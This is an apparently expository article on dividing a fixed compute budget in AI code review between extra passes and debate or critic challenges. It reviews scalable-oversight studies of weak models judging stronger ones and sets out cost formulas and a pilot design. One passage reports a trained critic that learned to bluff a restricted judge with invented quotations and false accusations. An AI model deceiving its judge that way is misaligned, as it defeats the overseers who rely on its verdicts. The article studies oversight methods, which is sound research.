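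Random assignment makes consultancy a weak baseline. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that when Khan and colleagues tested consultants of different strengths in 2024, judges agreed more often with the stronger ones and became less accurate. Khan and colleagues also found gains from debate, but their debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the quotations, which would likely help less in review because the judge can normally open the file.

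*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weak models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Recchia and colleagues report that open consultancy was much harder to beat reliably, and they found the same in their own study.

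### Two confident debaters, both wrong

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) let all participants choose their own positions. GPT-5-mini debated with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. The tasks were Python functions with automatic tests, from a repaired version of the BigCodeBench benchmark, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring the rule that transforms a coloured grid.

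In one form of debate, two models each proposed a solution and argued about both. In the other, one model proposed a solution and a critic responded to it. Each form had a matching consultancy without interaction and a version in which the judge saw only the solutions. The judge could accept or reject each solution, so two debaters could both lose.

Debate gave less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied with it in four and beat it in one. The conditions combine two sets of tasks, two pairs of models, one or two proposed solutions, and two ways of choosing speeches. In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate when shown only the solutions as with either method. Seeing a stronger model's answer helped the judge, but adding arguments about it brought no measurable further benefit.

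The worst results came from coding tasks with two proposed solutions. GPT-5-nano accepted 30% of the wrong solutions when it saw only the code, 39% after each model defended its own solution (consultancy), and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Something similar could happen in review if two models argued about whether an empty list or a missing key crashes a program, when the program doesn't crash.

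The judge's verdict after debate differed from its verdict on the solutions alone in 21% of cases, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. After consultancy, only 4.6% of verdicts changed.

Elasky and Nakasako later explained the 90% differently. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they and Goyal blame faulty tests and ambiguous task descriptions. One task asked for a series of dates that included the first and last day, but the correct answer under its test had one date fewer. Both debaters followed the description and the judge accepted their code, which then failed the test. These flaws can't explain the whole result, because only eight of the 16 conditions used coding tasks. Debate must also have done worse in at least three of the grid-puzzle conditions.

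#### Choosing the best of four speeches

In half of the conditions, debaters wrote four versions of each speech and the system kept the highest-scoring one. This helped debate on the grid puzzles but did little for consultancy. With GPT-5-mini and a single proposed solution, the judge's accuracy after debate rose from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was the only case in which debate did better than consultancy. Most of debate's improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

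Elasky and Nakasako think debate speeches vary more in quality, which leaves more to gain from selection. They take this as a tentative sign that training debaters could help. Selection is less attractive as a way to spend inference compute, because the debaters write four speeches for every one the judge reads. On these puzzles, the judge also did as well seeing only the solutions as with the best method that used speeches. On the coding tasks with a single solution, selection slightly favoured consultancy.

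### The critic's first verdict

The later study by Elasky and colleagues is more favourable to debate, and it separates a critic's opinion from the argument that follows. A stronger model proposes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, is free to agree or disagree with the solution, and it gives its reasons before seeing any defence. The two copies then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

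The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with its author's defence (open consultancy), the solution with the critic's first verdict, or the full debate. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct.

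These scores come from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's account *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026. The solve rates come from the paper and show how often each model solves the tasks by itself.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solve rates | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first verdict | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
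| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

In the top three rows, full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the critic's first verdict. Adding this verdict to the bare solution raised the score by 14 to 18.5 points, and the rebuttals changed it by little more than a point in either direction. The judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of the tasks. In the bottom two rows, neither the critic nor the rebuttals made a clear difference.

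The rebuttals were also expensive. Elasky and colleagues estimate that, with the Claude models, each puzzle cost $0.76 for the critic's first verdict and $1.55 for the full debate, not counting the original solution. The estimated wait rose from about 9 to 25 minutes. With the Gemini models and the larger Qwen models, the full debate cost around three to four times as much as the first verdict.

For review, this suggests spending compute on a second opinion rather than a debate. The arrangement that worked resembles having a checker write down its reasons and a judge read them alongside the finding. Like any checker, it can't add issues the reviewer missed.

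#### What the judge gained

Compared with consultancy, the critic mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen models, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7% after full debate, while wrongly rejected ones stayed at about 3.5%. In review, the equivalent would be fewer false alarms on the final list without losing real issues.

The critic helped the Claude judge, Opus 4.5, in the opposite way, by reducing wrongful rejections. When the judge saw only the solution, 21.0% of its verdicts were rejections of correct solutions. Adding the critic's first verdict cut this to 0.8%, while wrongly accepted solutions rose from 16.0% to 19.2%. A critic could similarly keep an overcautious judge from dismissing real issues.

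A commenter on the account pointed out that macro-F1 might exaggerate these gains, because it penalises lopsided verdicts and consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which were still 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points higher for debate than for consultancy in the three successful pairings.

The same commenter fairly objected that the setup looked more like a scaffolded grader than adversarial debate. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's verdict scored within three points of the critic. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic. A team that trusts the stronger model could use its verdict and skip the judge. Keeping a weaker judge makes more sense when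 the team does not trust the stronger model, or when a person has to approve the result anyway.

### Which gaps in ability mattered

A large gap in problem-solving ability between paired models did not guarantee a benefit from debate. Among the three code pairings, the smaller Qwen models had the widest gap in solve rates, 13 percentage points, but showed no clear gain from debate. The larger Qwen models gained the most, with a gap of under 9 points.

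The three successful pairings were the ones in which the critic was clearly better than the judge working alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. All the critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough for a pairing to succeed.

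The judge also had to check what the critic claimed. In one contest problem, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The judge had accepted a solution after retracing the sample inputs. The critic pointed out that the program ignored the minimum possible total. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, found that the minimum for three nodes was 5, and rejected the solution.

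The gpt-oss judge failed a similar test. A program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic said so. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero. The code had no such rule, but the judge dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read sampled transcripts and label whether the judge checked anything itself. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critic checked in at least 91% of cases. No person verified these labels, and they are hard to square with the suspicion that judges rubber-stamp the critic's findings, though a judge may check superficially and still adopt the critic's conclusion. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and the pairings that benefited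 were the most capable overall.

A team can measure both conditions on a small set of findings it has already confirmed or rejected. It can compare the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone, then read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. Critics also invent objections. They wrongly rejected a correct solution in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code tasks but under 2% of the puzzles, perhaps because a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run it.

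#### A better judge instead

Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model they had used for the debaters. The judge's score when it saw only the solution rose from 66.1 to 80.1, while its score after a full debate barely changed. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

A simpler prompt had a similar effect, halving debate's lead to 7.3 points. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the author's defence and construct its own test, which led the smaller judge to reject too many correct solutions. With the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points, which is within noise. Much of debate's apparent benefit therefore came from making up for a judge that a team could have improved directly. However, the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, so a team would have to test the prompt on its own judge.

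Consultancy can also be too weak a control, which makes debate look more useful than it is. Elasky and colleagues' updated account adds three pairings on mathematics problems. With the gpt-oss models, debate beat consultancy 74.6 to 68.2, but the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the solution. In consultancy, the solution author's one-sided defence had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about the solution-only level. With the smaller Qwen models, full debate scored 57.5 and the solution alone 62.5. Only the larger Qwen models did better after debate than with the solution alone.

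#### Was the compute equal?

Elasky and colleagues did not match compute in the main comparison. On code, full debate with the larger Qwen models used an estimated 60,300 tokens per task, compared with 38,000 for consultancy and 21,100 for the solution alone.

In one check on code, two consultants each proposed and defended a solution. This doubled the compute for consultancy but did not clearly improve the score with the larger Qwen models, and it lowered the score with the smaller ones. But the second consultant defended its own solution and never examined the first consultant's, so the check is weak evidence about whether a second independent opinion on the same solution would have worked as well as a debate.

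In all three successful pairings, the critic's first verdict scored at least 13 points higher than consultancy while using roughly 20% to 36% fewer tokens, so extra compute can't explain that lead. It used 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens as judging the solution alone. Nobody tested spending those tokens on repeated verdicts by the judge, or spending the tokens used for rebuttals on two or three critics working separately. The second comparison is the relevant one for review, because it would compare an argument with independent opinions using the same amount of compute.

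### People as judges

Debate has done better with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns each. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single consultant left it at about 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

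*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate when people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

The advantage was smaller in a more realistic setting, where people knew the model's answer and that the model was usually right. Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 192 participants, half of whom read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. A maintainer who uses a generally reliable reviewer is in much the same position as these participants.

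These experiments can't show whether people need the debaters' exchange or only the opposing case, because consultancy offers neither. Several independent human judges may also be more accurate than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a weighted vote after the debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of model judges did not improve significantly under any voting or discussion method. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority abandoned their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

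### When a rebuttal helped

A rebuttal did help in one training experiment. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Letting the solver rebut the critic brought no advantage with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. With this restricted judge, adding a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate.

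In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' study were not trained this way and were not penalized for agreeing with a solution, which may be why answering them made so little difference. A critic told to reject as many findings as possible could put similar pressure on a weak judge, and the reviewer might then need to reply to keep a real issue on the list.

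## Dividing a fixed budget between passes and argument

A team can split its budget by running a few passes, seeing what they find, and then choosing between another pass and a challenge to the existing findings. A challenge can be a single verdict from a checker or a full exchange with replies. Both remove findings, so the same arithmetic applies to them, although they differ in accuracy and in how much compute they use.

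The choice depends on what a false finding costs. Count each real issue on the final list as worth 1, and let c be the cost of a false finding on the same scale. If dismissing a false alarm takes 15 minutes and catching a real issue saves two hours, c is 0.125. The list is then worth

real issues − c × false findings

The next unit of compute (the price of one pass) should go wherever it raises this value most, until the gain no longer covers the price. If a pass has a chance p of finding a given issue and a chance q of raising a given false alarm, then after k passes one more adds

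Σ p(1 − p)^k − c × Σ q(1 − q)^k

A challenge works on the existing list. If the list has R real issues and F false findings, and the challenge keeps a share a of the real ones and b of the false ones, it adds

c × (1 − b) × F − (1 − a) × R

plus the value of anything new that the challenger finds. The table applies both formulas to the 20-issue example with its 40 possible false alarms. The challenge keeps 90% of real issues and 20% of false findings, and the last column ignores the price of compute.

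| Next step | Real issues | False findings | Worthwhile if c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth pass | +1.2 | +2.9 | below 0.41 |
| Seventh pass | +0.5 | +2.1 | below 0.24 |
| Ninth pass | +0.3 | +1.7 | below 0.20 |
| Challenge after six passes | −1.4 | −15.0 | above 0.10 |
| Second challenge to the same list | −1.3 | −3.0 | above 0.43 |

A second challenge has few false findings left to remove, but if it is as accurate as the first, it still drops a tenth of the real issues. A model that repeats its earlier judgements would remove fewer findings.

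Extra passes are also more worthwhile when a challenge will follow, because the challenge filters what they add. Once its findings have been challenged, the seventh pass contributes about 0.5 real issues and only 0.4 false findings.

Nobody knows p and q in practice, but a team can estimate the gain from another pass by counting the confirmed issues that only one of its k passes reported and dividing by k. On average, this equals the number of issues the latest pass added, and the next pass will add slightly fewer. In the example, five passes leave 4.3 issues reported only once, so the estimate is about 0.9 issues per pass. In the Pillow runs, 55 findings appeared in only one of ten runs, so the tenth run added about 5.5 findings on average, real or false.

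### Nine units on the 20-issue report

A budget of nine units is enough for nine passes, or for six passes and three units of challenge. Six passes produce a list of 14.3 real issues and 18.7 false findings, and the challenge reduces these to 12.9 and 3.7. The last three columns give the value of each list.

| Design | Real | False | c = 0.05 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine passes, union | 15.6 | 24.5 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
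| Nine passes, two votes needed | 12.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Six passes, then challenge | 12.9 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The union is best when dismissing false findings takes little effort. It beats the challenge until c reaches 0.13, where the reader is willing to dismiss about eight false findings to get one more real issue. A security team might accept that, but a maintainer with ten minutes would not. The vote is never the best of the three here, because the challenge beats it on both real issues and false findings.

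The challenge keeps that advantage only if it drops few real issues. The vote ends with 12.5 real issues, and the challenge starts with 14.3, so to match the vote on issues found it must keep at least

12.5 / 14.3 = 87%

of them. It must also keep no more than 48% of the false findings to match the vote on those.

The challenge can keep fewer real issues if the team is willing to lose some for a cleaner list. With the same filtering of false findings, it must keep 78% of the real issues to match the vote's value when c is 0.25, and 69% when c is 0.5. But when c is below 0.06, even a challenge that keeps every real issue is worth less than the nine-pass union, because the three extra passes find 1.3 more real issues.

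It is uncertain whether real challengers reach 87%. The critics that Elasky and colleagues tested on programming problems rejected correct solutions in 3.0% to 10.7% of all tasks. Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the solutions were correct, so the critics rejected about 4% to 16% of the correct ones, a range that includes the 13% limit implied by 87%. The self-critique loop that Pereira and colleagues tested with GPT-5.2 ended with 36% fewer valid suggestions than a single pass, although the loop was not designed as a filter.

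The compute needed for the challenge is just as uncertain. Three units have to cover 33 findings, so each session must handle about 11. If every finding needed its own exchange, and every exchange had to process the whole report again from scratch, three units would cover fewer than three findings.

### What extra dollars bought on real pull requests

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured the costs and gains of several ways to use more compute. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories, each with one bug that people had confirmed. In half, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half somebody fixed it later. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the bug among its top five findings, averaged over the two halves.

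| Setup | Bugs caught | Cost per review | Points gained per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 57.3% | $1.77 | |
| Second agent improves the review | 59.6% | $3.62 | 1.2 |
| Three reviews, combined | 60.8% | $6.31 | 0.8 |
| Five reviews, combined | 62.0% | $9.77 | 0.6 |
| Three reviews by different models, combined | 59.8% | $6.24 | 0.6 |
| Lead agent with sub-agents | 58.5% | $6.44 | 0.2 |
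| One review, comprehensive prompt | 62.7% | $1.59 | no extra cost |

The standard prompt asks only for important findings. The comprehensive prompt asks for all findings, ranked by severity, and it caught slightly more bugs than five combined reviews at a sixth of the cost. Using a better model was also more cost-effective than running more reviews. Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs in one review for $2.97. But the comprehensive prompt barely helped Opus 5, probably because Opus 5 already reported about six findings per review, compared with about three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

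Independent passes can find more than these figures show. An orchestrating agent combined the reviews into final lists that averaged only three to five findings, rather than keeping every finding. Counting the top ten findings raises the gain from three reviews from 3.5 points to 5.0. Yang and colleagues also measured only recall of one known bug per pull request, which does not penalize false findings, and they did not test debate.

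Dividing the work among specialists does not seem to help much either. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of code quality, with a single agent whose prompt combined all 18 sets of instructions. It also compared single and multiple agents that could use analysis tools. The single agents did about as well or better, at lower cost. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Other models scored the comments for qualities such as clarity and relevance, and these scores are little evidence of how many real bugs each system found. Still, both studies suggest trying a better prompt and a better model before dividing any budget between passes and argument.

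### Conditions that change the split

Low overlap between two passes is a reason to run a third, provided that the findings reported by only one pass are real. In Song's headline comparison of one Claude and one GPT-5.4 review, both reviews found only 35 of the 85 detected errors. A team should check a sample of its own unshared findings before running a third pass.

If one model keeps missing the same issues, more passes by that model won't find them, and neither will an argument between two copies of it. A different model may find them, but in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, three reviews by different models caught one point less than three by GPT-5.6 Sol. The same text can also mislead different models. In a pull request to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the description both stated what the code was supposed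 to do. Withholding the description from some passes, or telling a critic to check each stated intention against the code, might catch such a bug where another ordinary pass would not.

When a test can settle a finding, as in Otterson's experiments, running it is usually better than arguing. Yet in the review sessions that Yang and colleagues logged, agents ran code in only 8% of their turns. In one case, Claude Opus 5 ran code and proved that a library file was missing from a program's published output. When nobody can run the code, a debate can at least imitate a test. For example, the judge's instructions in Elasky and colleagues' experiments require "a concrete failing input with a traced wrong output" before the judge may reject a solution.

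The arithmetic above favours adding a challenge when false alarms are especially harmful, but the result depends on how the challenge is run. In Qiu and Gill's experiment, an exchange without a rule about evidence had a lower F1 than a single reviewer. A team can also start with only a critic's first verdict and add replies if it finds that the critic is dropping real issues.

A weak judge is a reason to spend compute on a critic that recognises real issues better than the judge does. The comparison should also include the compute a stronger judge would need, because using a stronger judge removed most of the benefit of debate in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

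When the artifact is long, the re-reading in a debate adds proportionally less (about 30% for 20,000 tokens in the earlier example), but a separate exchange over each finding means reading the artifact many times. Passes also miss more in long artifacts. After adjusting for other properties of the change, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of catching a bug fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in diff size (on a logarithmic scale). They recommend splitting unrelated changes into smaller pull requests, which helps either method.

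When time is limited, passes are a better choice than argument because they can run at the same time, if the software allows it. The five combined reviews in Yang and colleagues' experiment took about 25 minutes, compared with 4.5 for one, so they apparently ran in sequence. If there is time for some argument, one exchange is probably enough. Ferreira and colleagues saw nearly all of the benefit in the first exchange. In Huang and Caragea's product-photo experiment, two models did best with two or three rounds and slightly worse with four or five.

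### Passes first, argument only where there is doubt

Most findings on a merged list don't need an argument. Suppose a team runs seven passes over the 20-issue report, keeps every finding that at least two passes reported, and challenges only the 18 or so that a single pass reported. At 11 challenged findings per unit, the passes and challenges together use about 8.7 units. With the same 90% and 20% rates, the final list has 14.5 real issues and 9.0 false findings. That is two more real issues than nine passes with a two-vote threshold would give, with the same number of false findings.

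This mixed design has the highest value of the four when c is between about 0.07 and 0.31. Even with a poor challenger that kept only half of the real issues reported only once, the list would have 13.1 real issues, compared with 12.5 for the vote.

A finding that only one pass reports isn't necessarily disputed, because the other passes may never have considered it. A team can look for disagreement by giving every finding to two independent checkers. If each checker keeps 90% of real issues and 20% of false findings, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 9 of the 33 findings from six passes. On average, they will agree to keep 11.6 real issues and 0.7 false findings. The team can then limit argument to the 9 disputed findings, of which between two and three are real. Checkers that make the same mistakes will disagree less often, and the team won't argue over findings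 that both got wrong.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a vulnerability-finding system that challenges every candidate but controls what each challenger sees. In the first stage, one agent argues that the candidate is a vulnerability, and two others try to refute it. These two see only the claim, so the advocate's reasoning can't influence them. The candidate survives if the advocate describes a plausible attack and neither challenger produces a refutation based on the code. A model from another family later criticises the surviving candidates, working from a short summary.

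Requiring challengers to refute a candidate with evidence from the code keeps them from removing it over vague doubts. But either challenger can still remove a candidate alone. If each wrongly refutes 10% of real issues and their errors are independent, only 81% of real issues survive both, below the 87% break-even in the example. A team that adds challengers should therefore require them to agree before removing a candidate, or send contested candidates to a judge.

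A debate also needs a stopping rule. *HCP-MAD* (2026) uses debate between two different models only for questions that an earlier stage left unresolved. The debate ends when the models agree. If they keep swapping answers, or each repeats its own, the system stops the debate and passes the question to a further stage. The same rules would suit a reviewer and a critic, with unresolved questions going to a person.

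People may still have many cases to settle after a model adjudicates disagreements. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), several models audited automation scripts against a checklist and GPT-5 adjudicated their disagreements, but 424 cases (43%) still needed manual verification. The study reports an 81% reduction in manual work because the researchers checked only a sample of 79 of those cases, although GPT-5 had not resolved the other 345.

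### Predicting which cases need debate

Several research groups have tried to send only some questions to debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* has one model answer first and starts an exchange only if that model was unsure, judging by the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. Let u be the share of questions on which it is unsure, ρ the chance that a consulted model contributes a useful answer, and δ the increase in accuracy from seeing one. Then

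gain in accuracy ≥ u × ρ × δ

average cost = price of one answer + u × price of an exchange

If u is 20%, ρ is 50% and δ is 30 percentage points, accuracy rises by at least 3 points and the team runs an exchange on one question in five. The bound assumes that an exchange does no harm on average when the other model has nothing useful to add.

On 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with the selective method, using 1,100 tokens per question. A vote over seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate on every question scored 74.8% with 11,800. Running the selective method five times and taking a vote scored 88.0% with about as many tokens as the seven-answer vote. It solved eight more problems than that vote, a difference that could be due to chance.

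Confidence tracked accuracy. Across two models, 85.5% of answers in the most confident group were right, compared with 50.9% in the least confident group. But about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and these errors never reach a debate.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tests the assumption that debate does no harm. Its models labelled how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 labels and worsened 236. When the first model's confidence margin was below 0.6, debate improved 54 labels and worsened 41. When the margin was above 0.8, about 30 of the 49 changes made the label worse. Each of these differences could be due to chance, but together they suggest that confident answers should not be debated. The final system debated only 14% of the cases.

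Disagreement among independent answers is another signal that takes little compute to get, and Hu and colleagues tested it when they compared debate with a vote of three. On multi-step questions, choosing the better method for each question would have raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.7% to 56.0%. Debating only when all three answers differed raised it to 45.0%, or 11% of the possible gain. The same rule achieved 19% of the possible gain for Ministral 3 8B, but both gains are within noise.

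| Llama's three answers | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled a correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Disagreement helped identify questions where debate was safe, but not those that needed it. Of the 47 questions that debate corrected, 31 had a majority for a wrong answer, and in 17 of those the wrong answer was unanimous, although the abstract describes all 31 as unanimous. Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to name one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then to keep or change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 correct ones, so its responses couldn't help choose which questions to debate. Hu and colleagues note that the prompt's wording may have caused this result.

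A trained classifier may be better than a confidence threshold at deciding when to debate. In *iMAD* (2025), a model criticises its own answer, and a classifier uses signs of hesitation to decide whether to start a debate. On medical questions, this was more accurate than debating every question and used 68% fewer tokens than one standard debate method. On questions about images, a rival method that used a confidence threshold was about as accurate as a single agent. But the classifier skipped a debate that would have helped on 3.5% of questions, and started one that fixed an error on 3.4%. If both are shares of all questions, it started only about half of the useful debates.

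The severity label that a reviewer attaches to a finding is not a reliable sign that the finding is correct. Song found that the outside models labelled 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false positives. The labels in same-model reviews separated the two better, with 54.5% of correct findings and 28.2% of false positives labelled major or critical. Some of the false positives may be real faults that nobody planted.

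All of these signals require an existing answer or finding. An issue that no pass reported has no vote count, confidence score or severity label, so a team can use routing to improve the list of findings but not to decide where to search again.

### A pilot at equal cost

A team can test the choice on about 30 artifacts of its own. Past bugs make the best test material, and Yang and colleagues describe two ways to collect them. One is to find review comments that reported a bug the developer then fixed. The other is to start from a later fix and search the version history for the change that last touched the faulty lines. That change is often a harmless reorganisation, so someone must confirm that it introduced the bug. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of their filtered cases by hand and found 37 valid. They also removed all later history from the test repositories and restricted internet access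 so that the agents couldn't look up the fix. Planting errors is quicker and gives several known issues per artifact, but reviewers may agree more easily on planted errors than on natural ones.

The pilot needs three designs, all starting from the same saved set of passes:

1. More independent passes, pooled.
2. One or more independent checkers for each finding, with no reply.
3. A critic and a reviewer who can reply.

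Comparing the second and third designs shows whether the replies are worth their cost. The team should run the exchange first, because its cost is hard to predict, and then spend the same amount on each of the other designs. Each design should be run at least three times, with fresh passes each time. The best of Song's identical Claude runs found almost twice as many errors as the worst, so a single run of each design could easily make the worse one look better.

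Failed runs should be recorded in a separate column. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a synthetic test showing that the review software could count a cancelled review as complete. The study concludes that a review should count only if the process ended normally and returned a usable verdict.

Another model can match most findings to the known issues. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings. Disputed cases are harder to judge. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the final ruling on 21 of 25 records where two model judges had disagreed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched it on 4. Both were right on another 25 records where they had agreed. Opus's mistakes included filling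 in a step that was missing from the reviewer's explanation. Using two judges and reading every disagreement by hand is therefore a sensible minimum. In the same study, a finding counts only if it describes the known fault and the code supports it. The repaired code serves as a control, and reporting the same fault there is a false alarm.

Findings that match no known issue may still be real. The team should pool them from all three designs, merge duplicates, shuffle them, and have a person judge each one without knowing which design produced it. The judging will probably cost more than running the models. At 15 minutes each, 300 findings take 75 hours, so the team may have to judge only a random sample from each design.

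The team should fix c before it sees any results. For each artifact, it calculates the value of every design's list, averages over the repeated runs, and takes the difference between two designs. To get an interval, it draws 30 artifacts at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. It does this 10,000 times and keeps the middle 95% of the averages. It has to draw whole artifacts because findings about the same artifact tend to succeed or fail together.

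Thirty artifacts can reveal only large differences. With about that many, Song's intervals extended 6 to 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and halving that margin takes about four times as many artifacts. If the interval for the difference between designs includes zero, the team can choose the faster or simpler one for now. It should rerun the pilot when it changes models, since the prompt that improved GPT-5.6 Sol by more than five points did not improve Claude Opus 5.
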